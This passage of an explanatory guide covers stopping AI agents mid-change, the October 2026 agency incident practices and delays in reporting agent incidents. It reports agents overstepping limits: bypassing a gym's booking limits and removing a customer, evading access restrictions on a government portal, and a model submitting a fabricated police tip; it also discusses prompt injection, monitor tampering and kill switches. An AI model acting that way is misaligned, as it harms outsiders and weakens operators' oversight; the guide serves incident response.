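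A signal is a notification rather than a command, so the receiving company decides how to respond. Both companies have to support the standard and agree on which identifier refers to the agent. Because the signal may arrive late or not at all, short-lived tokens are still needed as a fallback. They expire whether or not the signal arrives.

### When a stop leaves a change half finished

Stopping an agent can cause damage. If the engineer uses the kill switch when only servers 1 and 2 have the new five-second limit, the shop is left with the mix of limits that can overload some servers when the database is slow. Or the agent may have taken server 2 out of rotation for a restart and no longer have permission to put it back.

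The agent could finish its current repair before it stops, which makes sense if the shop is only shutting it down for maintenance. But if the engineer suspects that planted text has misled the agent, she can't trust its next step. The release program should then complete or reverse the change using its own permission, which the kill switch must not revoke.

The engineer can ask the gateway for a list of unfinished changes. It contains open change records with some steps completed, and any calls with no recorded result. The gateway's log doesn't show whether a call without a result took effect, so she has to check the load balancer itself. If the agent was restarting servers during an outage, she also has to take over that work.

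### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but "may also apply" to organisations that deploy the agents.

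The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, so the redirected checkout would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. If the maintenance agent worked around a change freeze on its own initiative to close a ticket, that could be a control incident even without an attacker.

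Much of the advice also applies to the shop. The agencies recommend mechanisms that can quickly block or end an agent's activity, and security controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also suggest canaries, and shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before agents restart, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

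The TechRadar writer mainly objects that the document neglects the outside organisations that agents harm. He counts about 30 disclosed cases between July and October 2026 and estimates that half reached outside parties, none of which were training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host and network but not identities and tokens, which are often the best evidence an affected company has. His firm sells security services to such companies.

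The criticism is partly fair. The agencies do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for reports from outsiders, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens. But the document is written for the agent's operator. TechRadar points out that it tells developers to revoke credentials under their own control, which leaves a victim to find and revoke any access in its own systems.

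Agents can also harm outsiders when nobody is testing them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a news report of an AI assistant that bypassed a gym's booking limits and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal. Its user had not explicitly approved these actions, and the customer who lost the place had no say in how the assistant worked.

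MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guide for AI, possibly with a separate part on malfunctions and misuse, and to examine how its guidance on logs should cover AI.

### Two delays in reporting incidents

TechRadar's article gives two figures for how long an incident can stay hidden from those affected, 72 days and 84 days, but they measure different intervals.

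On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip was sent, and notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent.

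The other case involved an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 June the agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency affected, was notified on 10 September, 84 days later. The comparable figure for the police tip, also counted from the act to the notification, is 81 days. The Australian dates come from press reports and don't show how much of the delay passed before OpenAI noticed.

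Both delays came close to 90 days, which is how long companies typically keep their logs, according to TechRadar. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that the Philadelphia police could still find the original submission in the website's records. A few weeks later, a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had only the developer's account. The shop should keep its own logs, including those of requests from other people's agents, for at least a year.

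Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after the police tip became public, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. A notice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The researcher who found CISA's exposed keys got no answer to nine emails, and his warning finally reached the agency through a reporter. The shop should publish an address for such reports, separate from customer support, and have the engineer on duty check it.
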